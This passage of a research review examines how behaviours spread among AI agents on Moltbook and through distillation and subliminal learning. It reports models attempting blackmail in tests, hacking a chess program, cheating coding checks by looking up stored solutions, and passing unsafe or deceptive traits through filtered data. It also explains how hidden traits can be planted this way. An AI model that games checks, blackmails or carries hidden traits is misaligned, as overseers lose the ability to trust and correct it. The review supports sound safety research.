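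The meetings between warned agents and carriers are a closer parallel to a safe disposition. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its instructions and be more sceptical in future. Honest warnings also kept cheating down in Vaid's networks. In both cases, though, agents influenced those they contacted directly. For caution to spread like a mind virus, the persuaded agents would have to go on to persuade others. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes how agents in the research swarms that Paglieri and colleagues studied began to report and police exploits independently, so the safe behaviour there seems not to have passed between them.

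Drift may somewhat favour safe ideas. If agents reshape what they hear to fit their default instructions, an idea that already agrees with those instructions should change less as it spreads. But a safe idea that comes with directions to pass it on looks like an attack. The warning tells agents to refuse anything they are asked to do and then propagate, whatever its content, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected even benign actions of this kind. Safe ideas spread this way would therefore have the most difficulty reaching the most careful models. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cites an earlier study in which measures that limited the spread of malicious instructions impaired collaboration.

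If a safe disposition did spread by contagion, any loss of performance it caused would affect its spread differently than in the payoff models. Suppose agents that hold it score lower, so operators reset or replace them twice as often. In the epidemic model, this doubles the recovery rate and halves *λ*. If *λ* fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the disposition would persist on the scale-free network with an average of six links per agent, but the share of agents holding it would drop from about 7% to 0.25%.

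## Moltbook, a social network of deployed agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues designed their chain of brief meetings to resemble networks such as Moltbook, an internet forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. It is the only large network of agents outside the laboratory with public data. Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, with topic forums called submolts and a rule that people may only watch. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It runs on the owner's computer and connects a language model to messaging apps and other tools.

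Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026 and moved its team to Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The site is still running.

Estimates of Moltbook's size depend on whether one counts registered or active accounts. Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents when Meta bought it, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. But in the first days, about 17,000 people owned 1.5 million accounts. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found that only 120,811 accounts had posted anything by 9 March. The number of agents active each day peaked at 33,790 on 11 February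 and then declined.

### How agents join and return

An owner adds an agent to Moltbook by having it install a skill, a text file that teaches an OpenClaw agent to do something new. The Moltbook skill tells the agent to add a line to its list of recurring tasks, which OpenClaw runs every 30 minutes by default. The line tells the agent to fetch an instruction file from Moltbook's server and follow it. During the period that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, the file told agents to check the feed and perhaps comment or write a post.

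The agents are therefore on two graphs. One is the comment network, in which agents read and answer one another. The other is a star with the instruction file at its centre, in which copying runs only from the file to the agents. No agent can edit the file, so a habit that starts in an agent cannot spread this way, but a single edit to the file reaches every agent that keeps checking in. In the theory of copying graphs, this is a network with a single source. Meta now controls that source because it runs the server.

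The agent permanently stores only the line telling it to fetch the file and rereads the rest each time, so an instruction can disappear as quickly as it arrived. A deleted instruction would survive only in agents that had copied it into their own notes.

Skills offer a more lasting route. OpenClaw users share them through a public registry called ClawHub, which held more than 5,700 skills by February 2026. Almost half of the 971,325 links that Zerhoudi and colleagues found on Moltbook led to ClawHub. An agent that follows such a link and installs a skill keeps a copy of the method on its computer, but nobody has published data on how often this happens.

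### What happened when the file changed

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes, then compared agents' behaviour before and after each one.

| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | None visible |
| 5 February | Check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
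| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day posts and comments fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general forum | Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before posting, looser rules on following others | Posts rose by 160% |
| About 1 March | Checklist rewritten, with advice not to post merely because time had passed | Posts fell by 48% |

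They conclude that hard limits change behaviour at once, whereas agents ignore advice until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. Their figures only partly support this. After the ban on cryptocurrency posts, their share of posts in the general forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. The number of other posts there must have fallen by about 79%, so most of the drop in cryptocurrency posts was part of a general decline. The limits on new agents allowed 20 comments on the first day, but the average fell from about 29 to 0.4, so something else must have changed as well.

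The March checklist made it agents' first priority to reply to comments on their own posts. Over the next four days, post authors took part in 12.7% of threads, compared with 13.1% before. The checklist also told agents to upvote what they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Agents don't necessarily act on the text in a shared file, even though the file can deliver it to all of them.

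### Who reads whom

Three studies have measured the comment network over different periods, including *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026), which covered the first 12 days, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which covered the first month. Reciprocity is the share of links from a commenter to an author that also run the other way.

| | Price and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
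|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 28 January to 8 February | 27 January to 28 February | 27 January to 9 March |
| Posts | 20,040 | 1.0 million | 1.3 million |
| Comments | 192,410 | 3.2 million | 6.7 million |
| Reciprocity | 1.0% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Price and colleagues could collect at most 100 comments per post, so their reciprocity figure may be too low. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare theirs with 22% on Twitter, but the Twitter figure measures mutual follows, and following takes less effort than commenting. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit, a more similar site, and also finds less reciprocity among the agents.

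In the first 12 days, 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes, though posting was spread much more evenly. The accounts that attracted comments were mostly different from those that wrote them. When Price and colleagues ranked accounts on each measure, no account was in the top 20 of both. One account received comments from 288 others but commented on posts by only 12.

This separation probably makes hubs less important for contagion than in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's disease model, where hubs both catch and pass on infections easily. An account that many agents read but that reads few can spread its ideas but seldom picks up anyone else's. Some accounts were exceptions, including one that received comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401. Agents can also read posts without commenting, so the reading network must be denser than the comment network.

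Conversations on Moltbook were short. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of threads contained only direct replies to the post, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. The site therefore seems closer to Papadopoulos and colleagues' mock social network, where ideas hardly spread, than to their chain of longer conversations.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) found short paths between agents in a small sample, averaging 3.4 steps. But paths that followed the direction of the comments hardly ever led back to the agent where they started. Judging by the reported averages, the sample had about 380 agents. These formed 366 groups in which every agent could reach every other by following the comments, and nearly all of these groups contained only one agent. An idea in such a network could spread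 outwards but would rarely return to agents that had dropped it.

Price and colleagues also linked agents that had posted in the same forum. This co-participation network had about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or 62% of all possible pairs, because so many agents had posted in the general forum. By that measure, the population was close to well mixed. When they left out forums with more than 100 members, the remaining 804 agents fell into 99 tight communities. The population could therefore look well mixed or clustered depending on which shared forums counted as links, an ambiguity also found in Allen and colleagues' zebra records.

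### Form without function

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook has the form of a social network but not its function. They note that threads were short, about 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post, and 98% of agents never posted in a forum matching their profile. Most forums covered nearly every topic, whatever their names.

Later data suggest that some forums did become distinct. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 active forums over the 100 days to 6 May. The forums' vocabularies grew further apart, and within each of 12 forums, posts became significantly more alike. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because Li and colleagues excluded the general forum and thousands of tiny ones, and observed the site for two months longer.

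### Risky instructions and replies to them

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained language that might lead another agent to act. The measure counts words such as "run", "use" and "should", so it includes much harmless advice. These posts drew more replies containing warnings like "unsafe" or "risky" than other posts. Manik and Wang interpret this as agents enforcing norms, although replies to a post about computer security would contain those words anyway. They had no record of whether any agent carried out an instruction, or decided against it because of a warning.

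Complaints about spam are a clearer case of agents objecting to others' behaviour. On 9 February, 96% of the day's posts were short pieces of code for claiming a cryptocurrency token. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the spam in forums unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of these were complaints. The complaints had no evident effect, and in the week after 25 February, cryptocurrency posts made up 53% of posts in the general forum. Agents rarely used downvotes, the one sanction they had. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received one.

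The share of safe content varied widely by topic. Jiang and colleagues, in a study reviewed by Weidener and colleagues, found that 93% of technology content was safe, compared with 40% of political content. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same categories to a larger collection that included comments, and found that 67% of technology content and 0.2% of political content was safe. Their software labelled each item by its similarity to posts that people had already labelled, and anything it classed as merely "edgy" counted as not safe. The finding that technology content was safer than political content is therefore more reliable than the percentages in either study.

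Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 29.8% of toxic comments were on toxic posts, so they favour the explanation that some accounts produce harmful content wherever they go over the explanation that it spreads from posts to comments. However, only about 3% of all items were toxic, so toxic comments appeared on toxic posts roughly ten times as often as chance would suggest. Feng and colleagues similarly found that conflict made up 13.7% of comments on hostile posts and 3.6% on others. Neither result establishes contagion, because a political argument might attract agents that were already hostile. Individual accounts clearly mattered too, since ten of them produced a fifth of all the harmful content.

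### Did contact change the agents?

The best evidence suggests that Moltbook changed its agents little. Li and colleagues found that agents active for at least 10 of the 18 weeks did not become more alike, even in forums that became more uniform overall. The forums changed because of who joined and who stayed. Newcomers' first posts already resembled the forum they chose more than other forums (a similarity of 0.47 against 0.34). Agents whose posts were typical of their forum stayed active for 3.7 weeks on average, compared with 3.4 for the rest.

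Feng and colleagues report more change. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts that were less like their stated persona after their most upvoted post than before it. They attribute this to the upvotes. But they also found that agents generally drifted from their personas during their first week. They did not compare the upvoted agents with similar agents that received no upvotes, so the drift could have happened without the upvotes.

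Agents can also change together without influencing one another, for instance when they all respond to the same news or a new instruction file. Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, describes an earlier study of Moltbook that raised this problem. That study found that the site's content stabilised quickly, with little sign of agents gradually adapting. Kopteva's own measurements, which continued until early August, show that the feed's content shifted within hours, but they cover the feed as a whole and can't show whether individual agents changed.

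### Human authors, hidden actions and missing payoffs

Some of the apparent agents were people. Humans staged a famous post that seemed to show an agent urging others to develop a secret language, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*. Moltbook added a puzzle in February to keep people out, but a person can pass it by giving it to a language model. Other accounts were probably simple scripts. The most active one in Zerhoudi and colleagues' top 100 typically left 0.012 seconds between actions, too little time for a language model to write a reply. Owners can also rewrite an agent's instructions at any time, and *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study, credits humans with keeping the agents' output novel.

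Most accounts were active too briefly to change much. In the first 12 days, the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was under three minutes, and almost half of accounts acted only once. Even the longest study of individual agents lasted only 100 days.

The public data include text and votes but not the agents' files or their actions elsewhere. Researchers therefore can't tell whether an idea reached an agent's standing instructions, the place from which ideas spread best in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chain. They also disagree about whether Moltbook agents remember anything between visits. Weidener and colleagues say OpenClaw's memory lasts across sessions, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents on Moltbook have no lasting memory. An agent could have picked up a dangerous habit from a post and followed it only on its owner's computer, where none of these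 studies would have detected it.

Moltbook also has no known payoff that selects among agents. Upvotes add to an account's "karma", but karma had almost no correlation with how active an agent was, and the account with the most karma had written only four posts. There is no sign that owners copy the instructions of high-karma agents. Typical agents did stay slightly longer, which is a weak form of differential success, but copies of them did not replace the agents that left, so Lewontin's condition of inheritance is not met.

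Owners may still be selecting among agents in ways the data don't capture. Each visit uses tokens that somebody pays for, and 93% of agents with at least five actions had become inactive before Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data. An owner might switch off an agent because its careful replies cost too much, or out of boredom. To find out whether a safe but costly disposition can survive on Moltbook, researchers would need to know which agents owners switched off, why, and whose instructions they used for the next agent.

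## Models trained on other models' outputs

A Moltbook agent stores what it picks up from other agents as text, which its owner can delete. Habits that a model acquires through distillation are in its weights and last much longer.

### Few teachers, many students

According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, training a model to imitate a stronger one costs less than the stronger one's original training. The saving is greatest for skills learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Developers can therefore use one expensive model's outputs to train many cheaper models. In this network, copying runs one way, from teacher to student, so a student's habits reach its teacher's successors only if a developer trains those successors on the student's outputs.

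Most students inherit from both the teacher and the base model whose weights they start from. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released six small models it had trained on answers from its large model R1. Four started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two from Meta's Llama. A student can also have several teachers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team notes in a research update that the open model Olmo 3 learned from answers by R1 and another Chinese model, QwQ-32B.

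Student models pick up their teachers' habits as well as their skills. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) finds that a coding model trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at work used its teacher's full range of actions. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), students reproduced their own teacher's grammatical patterns more than those of other models. Such similarities could help outsiders work out which models were trained on which others' outputs when developers don't disclose it.

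### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Give a copy of a model a trait, for instance with a system prompt that tells it that it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
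2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than it did before training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* that Cloud and colleagues' filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) includes control students that train on numbers from a model without the prompt, to check that numbers alone don't cause the change.

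The size of the effect varies widely. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) found that students of a teacher that preferred cats named a cat in 42% of answers about an animal they love, compared with 8% for the original model. When asked for a favourite, students of a teacher that preferred the colour crimson named it 65% of the time, but students of a teacher that preferred owls named the owl only 9% of the time. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a preference given to the teacher through a prompt transferred meaningfully in only one of four models.

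Harmful traits can pass through harmless-looking data too. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, designed and run by an AI research system, in which a teacher model gave unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories. A filter kept only the teacher's safe answers. A student model trained on those answers gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of laboratory safety questions, compared with 20.3% for the untrained model and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary teacher.

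### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and one small training step gives the teacher a trait. If the student then takes a small step towards reproducing the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, the theorem shows that the student's weights will generally move some way in the direction the teacher's moved, and never against it.

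Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two weights, all starting at 0. Each model's liking for owls equals its first weight, and its answer to a number question is the sum of both weights. Training the teacher to like owls raises its first weight to 1, so its answer to the number question also becomes 1. The student is then trained to give that answer. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer, and here the effects are equal, so both of the student's weights rise to 0.5. The student now has half its teacher's liking for owls, even though its training included no questions about them.

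The same weights would have different effects in a different base model. For example, if its answer to the number question were the second weight minus the first, training it to answer 1 would move the first weight to −0.5, away from the trait.

The theorem covers only very small steps and doesn't predict how strong the trait will become. It also doesn't strictly apply to a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because that teacher has the same weights as the student. However, Amjith and colleagues report that Blank and colleagues found that such a prompt acts much like a fixed push on the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar push.

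The experiments mostly agree with the theorem about shared starting weights. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that the liking for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) did find weak transfer between base models. Traits hidden in unrelated data therefore pass mainly between models that start from the same weights. Models of different sizes under one brand name usually start from different weights, so a shared name isn't enough.

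### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments trained the student with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how many independent changes it can make to each block of weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that traits passed best at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for a preference for eagles. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on traits and depends on the training method.

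Feng and colleagues replied in November 2026 that this comparison used the same learning rate, the size of each training step, for every rank. Low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks passed the trait on most strongly. With 25,800 examples from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

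Repeating the same examples was not a substitute for adding new ones. At higher ranks, student models trained on the same 10,000 examples 40 times still showed less of the trait than those trained on 25,800 examples twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible student can memorise a small set of answers, but that when the set is large, it is simpler to learn the bias that produced the answers.

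The effect therefore does not require LoRA. But Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest trait, so developers should not normally expect transfer as strong as 87%. Their 500,000 examples also all came from one biased teacher, while real training sets often mix sources.

Nief and colleagues' other criticism, that the effect depends on context, has held up better. Students of a teacher model with a preference for wolves named the wolf 50.4% of the time when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt. The figure before training was 8.9%. This dependence makes the trait less reliable but also harder to detect, because a developer who tests with a different prompt than users have may miss it.

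### Ten generations

Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through three chains of ten student models each. Every student started from the same base model and was trained on numbers generated by the model before it. The first teachers mentioned owls in all their answers to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first students and 21.1% in the tenth.

After the first step, each generation thus kept about 90% of the previous one's rate on average. A trait that fades this slowly can still spread through a branching graph. If each model taught two students that kept 90% of its rate, and people used all the models equally, the total number of answers mentioning owls would grow by 80% per generation.

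The three chains may overstate how well traits last, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the teachers for producing plenty of usable numbers. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so the filter removed most of its output and the trait died out.

The tenth-generation students still had the trait, although they never mentioned owls without the default system prompt. Their internal activity was shifted in the same direction as their teachers', and when Vo and colleagues added this shift to the untouched base model, it began to mention owls even without the prompt.

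In Weckbecker and colleagues' *Thought Virus*, hidden preferences also passed between six agents that exchanged messages but did no training. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe this as subliminal learning between interacting agents that neither side notices.

### Which traits travel together

A student model can acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher model a preference for one of 30 colours, cities or animals, then measured how the students' preferences for all 30 changed. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another option gained more than the teacher's favourite, usually a closely related one. The same broad groups of related options appeared in several model families and with other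 kinds of data, including code.

Teacher models pass on attitudes less reliably than topics. In Amjith and colleagues' experiments, students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. The attitude did matter for crimson, which students of the crimson-hating teacher named as a favourite in only 3% of answers, compared with 65% for students of the crimson-loving teacher. A teacher with a strong aversion to cheating therefore will not necessarily pass on that aversion through unrelated data, and might pass on little more than the subject.

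Traits that appear only under a particular condition are harder to transfer than general ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on numbers from this teacher answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names. Their training used the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that teachers trained to refuse in response to a trigger passed on little of this behaviour through text, but substantially more through probabilities.

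This could put some safe dispositions at a disadvantage. For example, a model can only show a habit of reporting faulty tests when it encounters one, and most training data contains no faulty tests.

### Ordinary text crosses between families

Dispositions pass between model families much more easily when the training data consists of ordinary answers instead of numbers. Google DeepMind trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo 3's training prompts, changing only which model had written the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, the student tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to attempt blackmail in a contrived test. With Olmo's original training answers, these tendencies were largely absent. Flash and Pro start from different weights, so subliminal learning through shared weights is an unlikely explanation.

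*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced this with models from different companies. Google's Gemma 4 31B attempted blackmail nearly every time in a similar test, and training on its ordinary answers raised the blackmail rate of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super from about 5% to 26%. In a separate experiment, a small Llama model was trained on answers from a Qwen model that often denied facts about topics censored in China. The Llama model denied about 1% of those facts before this training and about 35% after it, even though a filter had removed the only four China-related answers it found among the 20,000.

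Not every trait transferred to every student. For example, Gemma's tendency to blackmail did not transfer to a Qwen base model. When traits did transfer, faint traces of meaning in the data may have carried them. Feng and colleagues cite work on a related effect in which people and language models could often identify a hidden preference by reading data that had passed a filter.

Removing suspicious examples had little effect in either study, but replacing their answers worked. About 4% of Conmy's prompts involved role-play. Deleting them left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26%, whereas replacing Gemma's answers to them with answers from a model that seldom blackmailed cut the rate to 8.7%. Google DeepMind's team suggests that when developers delete examples, the student fills the gap with related behaviour learned from the rest. A different teacher's answers give it something else to learn.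 A developer can therefore protect a student by linking it to a better teacher, even for a small share of the data.

### When a cheat becomes a training example

In the examples so far, a person chose which model's outputs to train on. In much of today's training, a program chooses by keeping or rewarding whatever passes an automatic check. A cheat that passes counts as a success, and the next version of the model learns from it. Vaid's agents copied accepted cheats from a record they could read, but here training builds the cheat into the model's weights.

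*The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives figures for one such check on coding tasks. The model looked up a stored copy of the solution in only 4.32% of attempts, but those attempts passed 72.3% of the time, about 12 percentage points above the baseline. If a developer kept only the passing attempts, the share of look-ups would rise to about 5.2%. If the model then reproduced each behaviour as often as it appeared in the training data, and pass rates stayed the same, the share would reach about a quarter after ten rounds, even if no one preferred cheating.

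The training record may not reveal cheating. If a checker accepts 80 of 100 answers, the record shows 80 acceptances whether all 80 are correct or 20 of them are cheats. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that, because of this kind of ambiguity, nothing in the record can separate the two cases, and rising rewards can hide a growing share of cheats. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rewards from one trained checker diverged from GPT-4o's judgement of the same answers after about 450 steps, and the answers later became much worse by GPT-4o's judgement.

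Information from outside the check can break the cycle. The developers of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a language model, audited its work during training and had a separate AI grader set the reward for confirmed cheats to zero. Confirmed cheats stayed below 2% of attempts, but that figure excludes any cheats the grader missed, which training would still reward.

A student model might learn to cheat from a teacher that tends to cheat, even if a filter removes every example of cheating from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues built a teacher that tried to hack a chess program in every game, then trained students on 100,000 number sequences it had generated. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the tendency. These students also learned from the teacher's probabilities and shared its base model.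 A company that trains on a rival's published answers usually has neither the rival's probabilities nor its base model, so the risk is greatest when developers train new models on their own earlier ones.

### A few models with many descendants

If many developers build on the same base model, its dispositions become the starting point for all of them. The base model is then a single source, as in Lieberman and colleagues' networks. Qwen models, for example, recur across developers. DeepSeek used them as the base for four of its six small models, and Olmo 3 learned partly from QwQ-32B, also a Qwen model. These examples don't establish how much of the copying graph depends on Qwen.

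When many products derive from the same base model, extreme outcomes become more likely, even if the average stays the same. Suppose each base model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw that all its descendants inherit. If 100 products use 100 different bases, five of them will have the flaw on average, and the chance that 50 or more do is practically zero. If half the products share one base, the average is still five, but the chance that at least 50 have the flaw is 5%. A safe disposition could likewise reach half the products because of one developer's decision.

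A popular base model also creates more opportunities for subliminal learning. If ten bases are equally common, a randomly chosen teacher and student have the same base 10% of the time. If one base has 60% of the models and eight others have 5% each, the chance rises to 38%.

Shared weights can also help with detection. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, compare how several datasets from one teacher change a student's weights. What the student learns about each task varies between datasets, but the hidden trait stays the same. They recovered animal preferences from this common part without knowing what to look for, and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. It is not yet known whether this works for a disposition as complex as cheating.

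### Do safe dispositions survive?

Some dispositions pass to a student model from another family, but the evidence gives no reason to assume that any particular one will. Conmy added 660 questions about China, with honest answers from a Gemma model, to a Llama student's training data, and the student's rate of false denials fell from over 30% to about 5%. Adding the same questions with a Qwen model's answers raised the rate to 48%. Honesty can pass between families when the training examples directly require it.

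Training a student model only on safe examples may do little to make it safer. In Wang and colleagues' laboratory experiment, the ordinary teacher's student trained only on safe answers, but its rate of unsafe responses was just two points below the untrained model's. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) also warns that a student can match its teacher's general performance without inheriting all of its behaviour, and that distillation can change a model's social biases in ways that standard scores don't show.

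Further fine-tuning can also weaken a safe disposition without anyone selecting against it. Feng and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in many unrelated situations. A downstream developer could cause similar damage by fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, however safe the base model was.

One proposed protection is to penalise the model during fine-tuning for departing from its original behaviour. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which such a penalty kept bad behaviour confined to the topic of the training data. But in their own experiments, similar penalties made hidden preferences transfer more strongly. A developer who uses one to preserve a base model's safe behaviour may therefore make the model more susceptible to picking up a teacher's unsafe behaviour.
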